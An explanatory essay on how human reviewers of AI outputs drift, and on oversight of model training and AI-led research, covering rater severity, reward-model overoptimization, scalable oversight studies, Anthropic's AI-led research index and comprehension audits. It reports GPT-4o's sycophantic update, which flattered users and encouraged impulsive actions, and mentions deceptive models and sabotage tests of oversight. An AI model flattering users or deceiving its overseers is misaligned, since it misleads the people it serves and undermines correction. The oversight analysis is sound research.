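The timing of the repeats determines which changes they can detect. Zamaraeva and colleagues gave two annotators two batches, each with 40 hidden repeats of items from that same batch. The annotators kept the same label on 76% and 84% of the repeats. One annotator found more uses annoying in the second batch than in the first, a change that repeats within a batch could not have revealed. The insurer should include repeats from the same morning to detect fatigue and from earlier quarters to detect slower drift.

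### Overlap, retraining and rotation

When several reviewers judge the same items, an analyst can see who differs from the rest. In *How LLMs Respond to Escalating Delusions* (2026), four raters scored the same 449 daily sets of responses from AI models. On the main scale, which measured how far a model recognised the problem, one rater averaged 2.47 and the others between 2.09 and 2.21. Using the median score limits the effect of one harsh or generous rater. If three raters give a 2 and one gives a 3, the average is 2.25 but the median is 2.

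The overlap also showed that, in the first round, different raters applied a yes/no flag for referrals to between 6% and 38% of the items, which suggests that they were using different definitions. A median can't solve that problem, so reviewers in that position need a clearer rule.

Overlap can miss a change that affects every reviewer. If all the insurer's reviewers become stricter after a fraud scandal, they will still agree with each other, and only the old claims will show the change. The two methods work best together, as in the study of AI job interviews, where shared batches let the researchers separate a 0.79 gap between two reviewers from changes in the interviewer.

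Once the insurer knows that a reviewer's standards have drifted, it can retrain them on sample claims, as exam boards do with new markers. There is little evidence that this works. Raczynski (2014), in *Comparing the Effectiveness of Self-Paced and Collaborative Frame-of-Reference Training on Rater Accuracy*, notes that researchers have studied such training far less in large writing tests than in workplace psychology. Raczynski's experiment randomly assigned 66 raters to self-paced or collaborative training, so it can't show how much better either is than no training, or how long the effect lasts. The insurer should test retrained reviewers on old claims that weren't part of the training, and test them again a month later.

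Rotating reviewers stops one person's habits from shaping the figures for years and limits how long anyone works with the same classifier. None of these studies tested whether rotation reduces drift. Each change of staff can also shift the figures, as happened when a harsher reviewer joined the study of AI job interviews. The insurer should replace one reviewer at a time and have the old and new reviewers judge the same batch before the handover.

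### Regular unaided work

Keeping some work free of AI may not be enough to preserve skill. In the Polish study, doctors performed 648 colonoscopies without AI in the three months after it was introduced, or about 34 each, and the detection rate in those procedures was lower than before. If the AI caused the fall, this much unaided practice didn't prevent it, although the fall might have been larger with less practice.

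Measuring skill still requires unaided work, because nobody could have noticed the fall if every procedure had used AI. The insurer's blind samples can also measure skill if the insurer tracks how often each reviewer reaches the settled verdict. It should compare reviewers who approve the classifier's answers every day with some who never use it. If only the daily users get worse, the classifier is a likely cause, but if both groups do, the claims may have become harder.

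### Adjusting for severity

An analyst can also correct ratings for severity afterwards, as in the interview study, which adjusted for a gap of 0.79 standard deviations between two reviewers. But many of Congdon and McQueen's raters changed significantly in severity within a week, so an estimate from the first day could have been wrong by the last. *Two methods for the practical analysis of rating data* (2003) states that neither of the two usual approaches, modelling the raters' bias or treating a single rating as valid, has been very successful in practice, and proposes combining two independent ratings instead.

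Rescoring old work makes the adjustment more reliable. *The Effect of Year-to-Year Rater Variation on IRT Linking* describes a statewide reading and writing test in which markers rescored the first year's papers so that analysts could adjust the second year's results for changes in the markers' severity. The insurer's 200 repeated claims allow the same kind of adjustment.

Adjustment works better for totals than for individual cases. The insurer can conclude that its reviewers failed about 40 more answers than they would have in the previous quarter, but it can't tell which 40. Adjustment also can't make up for a reviewer who no longer notices faults.

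### When to keep the old standard and when to change it

All these remedies assume that the old standard was right. If reviewers have become stricter because they found a gap in it, retraining them would teach them to ignore what they learned. But if the insurer accepts every change in its reviewers' views, the classifier's measured accuracy could rise or fall even if the classifier stays the same.

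Three questions help to separate these cases. The first is whether reviewers can point to a clause, fact or consequence that the old standard missed. The second is whether people outside the team who haven't seen the verdicts reach the same conclusion. The third is whether the proposed rule leads to better decisions. To find out, the insurer should have reviewers regrade old claims under that rule and compare the decisions that change.

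The insurer's reviewers might begin to fail "payable" answers when the file contains no original receipt. They might also begin to fail "payable" answers about pipes that froze in empty houses, a case the standard doesn't mention.

| Test | Missing receipts | Frozen pipes |
|---|---|---|
| Stated reason | "Risk of fraud", although the policy accepts bank statements as proof | The policy requires owners to leave the heating on, and the standard omitted this |
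| Independent agreement | Outside reviewers would also fail 6 of 50 disputed answers | Outside reviewers would also fail 18 of 20 disputed answers |
| Old claims graded again | The rule would reverse 60 of 200 past payments, and investigators find no fraud in any of them | The rule would reverse 9 of 40 past verdicts, and a claims lawyer agrees with all nine changes |
| Decision | Keep the March rules and retrain the reviewers | Add the heating rule and relabel the affected claims |

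A change should pass all three tests, because each has a weakness. People can usually find a reason for a view they already hold. Outside reviewers may have read the same news about fraud and become stricter too. Regrading shows how many decisions would change, but someone still has to judge whether the new decisions are right. If a change passes all three, a manager with authority over the policy still has to approve the new rule.

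The hardest cases arise when reviewers relax a rule after seeing what the system usually produces. The two EvalGen users who came to accept outputs with a few ordinary nouns may have realised that those entries did no harm, or they may simply have got used to them. One way to check is to ask reviewers for a reason that doesn't mention how often such entries appear. "A reader can ignore the extra entry" would qualify, but "nearly all the outputs have one" would not. Without this check, reviewers could gradually lower their standards to match the system's usual output.

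While the question is open, the insurer should keep reporting results under the old standard and record how many verdicts are in dispute. This keeps the figures comparable and is easy to reverse. But it could leave a bad rule in force for weeks and harm policyholders. If the old rule may be causing wrongful refusals, managers can have people decide the affected claims without the classifier until the question is settled.

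When the insurer adopts a new rule, reviewers should judge one batch under both the old and new rules. Suppose that 780 of 1,000 answers are right under the March rules and 765 of the same answers are right under the new ones. If 760 of 1,000 answers are right under the new rules in the next quarter, the classifier's measured accuracy has fallen by half a percentage point, from 76.5% to 76%. Someone who compared the new figure with the old 78% would report a fall of two points, but 1.5 of those points came from the rule change.

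## Applying the checks to model training and AI research

Unlike the insurer's classifier, which stays the same while people check it, a model in training changes in response to its scores, so a mistake in the scoring can alter the model. AI research is also hard to check because its outputs include code and experiments that few people can judge without help.

### Why a reward model becomes less reliable

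A reward model predicts which answers people would prefer. To build one, a developer shows people pairs of answers, asks them to choose one from each pair, and fits scores to their choices, usually with the Bradley–Terry formula. The language model then writes new answers, the reward model scores them, and the training software makes the language model more likely to write the kinds of answers that score highly.

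An answer can score well because it is good or because the reward model overrates it. Suppose the answers' quality and the reward model's errors are independent and follow bell curves of equal width. If a developer picks the highest-scoring of 16 answers, then on average half of its lead in score over a typical answer comes from better quality and half from errors in its favour. Long training can make this worse by moving the model being trained towards answers unlike any that people have compared, where the reward model may make larger errors.

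Gao, Schulman and Hilton measured the effect in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022). They used a large reward model in place of people and trained smaller ones on its choices. They then pushed a language model towards answers that a smaller reward model scored highly. The smaller model's score kept rising, but the large model's score rose and then fell. When they simply picked the best of many answers, the gain in the large model's score roughly followed

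$$R = d(\alpha - \beta d).$$

Here $d$ measures how far the chosen answers have moved from the language model's original output, and $\alpha$ and $\beta$ depend on the reward model. With invented values of 1 for $\alpha$ and 0.25 for $\beta$, the gain peaks at a distance of 2 and falls to zero at 4.

| Distance from the original output, $d$ | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gain in the large model's score, $R$ | 0.75 | 1.00 | 0.75 | 0 |

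A developer who watched only the smaller model's score would have seen steady progress throughout.

Developers have responded by having people choose between the model's latest answers. In 2022, Anthropic described updating its reward models and its assistant roughly every week with new human feedback. Meta also collected choices in weekly batches for Llama 2 (2023). The answers came from recent versions of the chat model because a reward model can quickly lose accuracy on new kinds of output.

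A weekly round of labeling suits a model that changes every week, but it checks the reward model only if the developer keeps some of the new labels out of training. Suppose the developer holds back 300 pairs in which the reward model scores one answer a unit higher than the other. The Bradley–Terry formula predicts that people will prefer that answer 73% of the time. They prefer it in 174 pairs, or 58%, with a margin of error of about six points. In the same week, the same people judge 300 similar pairs from an older version of the language model and prefer the higher-scoring answer 72% of the time. The reward model is still calibrated on the old answers but overconfident on the new ones. The developer should go back to the older version or collect more labels before training continues.

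### OpenAI's GPT-4o update

Developers can also change a model's behaviour by adding a new source of reward. On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update that made GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT, more sycophantic. The updated model flattered users, endorsed their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. OpenAI began to withdraw the update on 28 April.

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI's early assessment was that this and other changes had together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, which OpenAI published a few days earlier, says the company focused too much on short-term feedback.

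Changing the weights on the training signals can reverse which answer a model learns to give. For example, if a candid reply scores 0.8 on the main signal and 0.5 on user ratings, while a flattering one scores 0.6 and 0.9, the model can learn to flatter when user ratings get enough weight.

| Weight on main signal and user ratings | Candid reply | Flattering reply |
|---|---|---|
| 80% and 20% | 0.74 | 0.66 |
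| 60% and 40% | 0.68 | 0.72 |

Neither signal has changed, but training now favours flattery.

OpenAI had some warning before the launch. Several expert testers said that the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off, and some were concerned about its tone and style, although nobody explicitly flagged sycophancy in the hands-on tests. Offline evaluations generally looked good, and so did an A/B test, in which a small number of users tried the new version. None of the evaluations required for launch measured sycophancy. OpenAI decided that the positive results outweighed the testers' impressions, and later described this decision as "the wrong call".

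The A/B test was also not fully independent of training, because its measures included thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which were now part of the training reward. If users tend to rate agreeable replies highly, training would encourage those replies and the test would count them as an improvement.

OpenAI said it would start treating problems such as hallucination, deception, unreliability and personality as reasons to block a launch. It committed to blocking launches based on indirect measurements or testers' impressions, even when A/B results look good. It also planned to add sycophancy tests to the launch process, give more weight to hands-on testing and, for some updates, invite users to try an early version. These changes are sensible, but OpenAI doesn't say in its posts how many testers have to object or who decides. It also gives no figures there for any of the tests, so outsiders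 can't judge how strong the favourable evidence was.

A vague objection from an expert is a good reason to run a specific test. OpenAI could have written 100 prompts in which users asked for approval of a bad plan, then had experts choose between replies from the old and new models without knowing which was which. If the experts had preferred the old model's reply in 70 cases, with a margin of error of nine percentage points, the people approving the launch could have weighed that result against the A/B test.

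### When people can't easily judge the answer

People who supervise a model that knows more than they do may not recognise a wrong reply as easily as OpenAI's testers could recognise an unpleasant one. Scalable oversight is the search for ways to supervise such models.

Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025), in *Confirmation bias*, tested two simple kinds of help for human judges. The questions had two possible answers each and covered law, medicine and Lojban, an invented language. The judges knew that the AI was usually but not always right.

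In the first study, 192 online workers answered four questions each, talked to a chatbot about them and could then change their answers. Half also read AI-written arguments for both sides before the conversation. In the second, 106 freelancers answered 48 questions each. For each one, they read GPT-4's reasoning and answer, then spent about 20 minutes researching the question online. Half also received a list of questions to research, written by GPT-4.

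| Study | What the judges had | Correct |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | No help | 55% |
| 1 | Conversation with the chatbot | 69% |
| 1 | Conversation and arguments for both sides | 73% |
| 1 | *Chatbot alone* | *75%* |
| 2 | AI's answer and online research | 74% |
| 2 | AI's answer, online research and AI's research questions | 73% |
| 2 | *AI alone* | *75%* |

Neither kind of help produced a significant overall improvement, and in both studies people would have done at least as well by accepting every answer the AI gave. In the first study, reading both sides did help when the chatbot was wrong. In the second, the initial group of freelancers did slightly worse with the research questions. A later group, who earned $15 for each correct answer, did about equally well with or without them. Experts thought only about 40% of the AI's research questions were likely to be useful.

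The averages in the first study hide many changes in both directions. The chatbot's original answer was wrong on 192 of the 768 questions, and people got 72 of those right. But their overall accuracy of 71% implies that they also got about 100 questions wrong that the chatbot had answered correctly. If a developer had used their verdicts as reference labels, the chatbot would have seemed about 77% accurate, close to its true accuracy of 75%. Yet about a fifth of the answers they endorsed were wrong, and training a reward model on their verdicts would have taught it to treat those answers as correct.

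Even the count of 72 successes overstates how well people found errors. In 20 of them, the chatbot supported the right answer during the conversation. In 40, people drew out contradictions or pieced together the answer from several responses. Recchia and colleagues warn that looking for contradictions would fail against a model that was consistently wrong or skilled at deception.

In the second study, people became more confident in the AI's answer after researching the question online, even when the answer was wrong, possibly because they found support for some of its claims and took this as support for the conclusion. Ten other people researched the questions without AI and averaged 73%. Their scores ranged much more widely than those of the 106 people who had seen the AI's answer, and two of the ten, at 90% and 88%, beat all 106. This suggests that showing everyone the same answer can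 hold back the best judges as well as help the worst, though the group was small and Recchia and colleagues did not assign people to it at random.

Each question had only two possible answers and the models are now old, so the percentages may not apply to current systems. The comparison with simply accepting the AI's answer is still useful. Recchia and colleagues reanalysed an earlier, more encouraging experiment and found that people may have succeeded by answering what they already knew and deferring to the model on the rest, a strategy that helps less as models learn more.

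### Judging AI-produced research

AI-produced research can be poor even when the software behind it works. Suppose an AI agent tests whether a new training method improves a model. The agent's code runs without errors, but the agent gives the new method twice as much computing power as the old one, so the comparison is unfair.

A reviewer who checks only that the code runs could approve this study. Someone who had already worked on the same question would be more likely to notice the problem. A laboratory that uses AI to study new questions may not have such a person, so it needs other ways to test its reviewers.

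### Anthropic's index of AI-led research

In September 2026, Anthropic published the share of its AI research and development that Claude "leads". Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* reports that this share rose from less than 1% in February to 26% in August. Anthropic's index uses a scale from Epoch AI, a research organisation, that runs from AL0 (no AI involvement) to AL5 (full autonomy). At AL3, AI "collaborates", doing large parts of a task under close direction. At AL4, it "leads", completing most of the task from a general request while a person supervises. More than 90% of the work was at AL3 or above, and none was at AL5.

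Anthropic built the index by having its own models rate Slack messages and other internal records. News reports describing the method mention no comparison with ratings by people, so the 26% comes from an automated scorer whose error rates the public doesn't know.

The most important errors are likely to be at the border between "collaborates" (AL3) and "leads" (AL4), because most of the work is at those two levels. Suppose the models wrongly rate a tenth of the AL3 work as AL4 and make no other mistakes. If 90% of the work is at these two levels and the index shows 26% for "leads", the true share is about 19%. The low figure for February doesn't rule this out, because Claude may have mostly done smaller jobs then, with few tasks close enough to the border for the models to overrate.

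In another study, of how people use Claude Code, Anthropic checked its model's labels against independent automatic logs. The model read transcripts and sorted the sessions by purpose. The logs recorded code changes in more than 90% of the sessions it labelled as creating or changing code. No such log can show who led a research project, so people have to judge that.

A staff survey would be a poor substitute. METR (2026), a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, criticised one that Anthropic used in its February risk report, citing its sample size, its wording and the difficulty of getting calibrated answers to such questions. METR concluded that the survey provided little evidence about the overall level of risk. Later informal polls on Slack illustrate the problem. Staff with access to the best internal model said on average that it made them about 12 times as productive, according to The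 Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*

In a November 2026 report, METR itself estimated that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as before October 2025. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) gives METR's range as 1.3 to 3 times. The two numbers measure different things, since faster individual work doesn't speed up the whole company by the same amount. METR still treated the polls as very weak evidence, partly because staff had put little effort into their answers.

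To ratify the index, Anthropic could do the following.

1. Draw 300 tasks at random from those its models rated, including tasks at every level, and record which version of the model rated them.
2. Have two people who didn't work on a task rate it without seeing the model's rating. They should interview the people who did the work, because Slack may not show that someone spent a day rewriting the AI's code.
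3. Publish a table that compares the human and model ratings at each level, and correct the 26% if necessary.
4. Have both people and the current model rate some of February's tasks again, to see whether the rise came partly from a change in the rater.
5. Ask someone outside the company to decide whether to keep, correct or withdraw the index.

With 300 tasks, the margin on a share of 26% would be about five points, enough to distinguish 26% from 19%.

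METR's November report could not serve as this check, because it examined how fast Anthropic's models were improving, not the ratings behind the index. Outside checks can also be hard to verify. METR had access to internal data and staff from 12 August to 29 October, but Infobae reports that most of the evidence METR found most useful is missing from the published version. In a post quoted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish acknowledged that the redactions made METR's work harder to check, but said the details could help others speed up. Publishing a table of human and model ratings would be less of a problem, since it could show how accurate the index was without describing any of the research.

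### Comprehension audits

A person can supervise and approve AI-led work without understanding it. In *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research*, Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield (2026) point out that the definition of "leads" doesn't require understanding. Users of coding agents approve commands almost automatically, which suggests that this is a real risk. Bodkin and colleagues quote the OpenAI researcher Daniel Selsam, who wrote, "I myself barely look at raw code anymore".

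They propose an oral examination for research teams, which would work like this.

1. Auditors based at the laboratory learn its systems and follow its projects.
2. They choose a piece of work, such as an experiment or a change to the training method. Some choices are random, and others follow signs that nobody reviewed the work closely.
3. They study the code, results and records before telling the team.
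4. They call the team to a meeting of about 90 minutes at short notice, so that nobody has time to learn the material for the occasion.
5. The team explains its design, code, decisions and findings. Members may use AI to find and display their work, but not to produce answers.
6. The auditors give a pass, a conditional pass or a fail, and the team can appeal.

Each important part of the work needs at least one person who can explain it, though they don't have to explain a neural network's behavior beyond what the field understands. If a team fails a check, the laboratory pauses every release that depends on the work until the team has fixed the problem. After repeated failures, a unit can lose its authority to release anything, and the laboratory may have to withdraw affected releases.

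No laboratory has tried these audits. For a pilot, Bodkin and colleagues suggest 22 audits over three months, with no power to stop releases. They estimate that the pilot would take about 1,000 hours of auditors' time (about 45 hours per audit) and 150 hours of staff time, not counting initial training and setting up access. If 10% of projects would fail an audit, 22 random audits have a 90% chance of including at least one of those projects.

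That calculation assumes that auditors recognise every failure. If they miss half, the chance falls to about 68%. The pilot's main test of the grading wouldn't reveal this, because it requires only that two auditors agree on at least 90% of their ratings, and two auditors who pass every team would meet that target. A better pilot would include some known failures, such as a few volunteers who spend a day studying another team's project and then pretend to be responsible for it. Auditors who passed them would probably also pass a real team that had crammed.

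Bodkin and colleagues also present evidence that people are reviewing AI-assisted code less closely. They counted reviewers' comments per thousand lines of code in more than 2,000 public repositories. By June 2026, changes with signs of AI use received comments at 36% of the early 2024 rate for all changes, and other changes at 46%. But the typical regular contributor was also submitting 2.8 times as much code. If reviewers had written as many comments as before, that increase alone would have cut the rate to about 35%. Reviewers may therefore be working as hard as before but giving each line less attention.

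Some objections are about incentives. An auditor who depends on a laboratory for income or access may be reluctant to fail its teams, and a laboratory may weaken the rules when a rival is ahead. Bodkin and colleagues suggest outside oversight of the auditors and, eventually, a law that stops laboratories from choosing their own auditors. Staff may also fear being blamed for systems they can't control, so the proposal bars managers from punishing anyone for a poor result.

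Anthropic has already promised some of the access that auditors would need. Ghaffary reports in *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development* that the company plans to bring in outside evaluators with access comparable to its employees'. OpenAI has made a similar commitment, but according to Bodkin and colleagues, neither company has agreed to test whether staff understand their work.

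A team can fully understand its experiment and still draw the wrong conclusion. The proposed rubric explicitly doesn't count errors of scientific judgement as failures of comprehension. An audit could therefore show that a laboratory has people capable of ratifying a result, but someone else would still have to check that the result is correct.

### How much AI help reviewers should have

That check may take an expert days, so laboratories have a strong reason to let AI help. Anthropic already relies heavily on automated review of its own agents. Mint reports that one monitoring system flags about 100,000 transcripts a week for further automated review and passes about 50 of the most urgent to people. People should also read a large random sample of the rest, because even if a sample of 300 contained no serious problem, up to about 1,000 of the 100,000 transcripts could still have one.

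AI help is more useful when people can verify it. In the study of court cases, reviewers could compare the AI's recommendations with a list of legal requirements, and the recommendations made the reviewers more accurate. In the confirmation-bias studies, people often had no reliable way to test the AI's reasoning. A model's bug report that cites line 40 of a program and includes an input that makes the program fail is easier to check than a persuasive paragraph about the whole program.

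AI help can also make an estimate look more precise while making it less accurate. Suppose a laboratory has 1,000 expert hours and 20% of its AI-produced results are wrong. Checking a result takes 20 hours without AI and five with it, but experts who use AI miss half of the errors.

| Method | Results checked | Estimated error rate |
|---|---|---|
| Without AI | 50 | 20%, give or take 11 points |
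| With AI | 200 | 10%, give or take 4 points |

The second estimate has the smaller margin, but the true rate lies well outside it. The laboratory could instead spend the same 1,000 hours having experts check 100 results with AI and different experts recheck a random 25 of them without it. It could then compare the two sets of verdicts on those 25 to see roughly how many errors the first experts missed, and correct the estimate accordingly, as in prediction-powered inference. With only 25 results the correction would be rough, so the laboratory would need to pool several rounds before relying on it.

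Using a model from another company as the assistant may reduce the number of shared mistakes, but two models can learn the same error from similar data. The laboratory should measure the benefit on work where it already knows the answer, for example by planting a fault in a finished experiment and checking whether experts find it more often with the assistant than without. Bodkin and colleagues describe a related proposal, in which a laboratory instructs an AI system to sabotage its research and tests whether the usual oversight catches the sabotage. For results that nobody can judge unaided, the laboratory can have a separate team repeat the experiment from its written description, without seeing the original code or the AI's conclusion.
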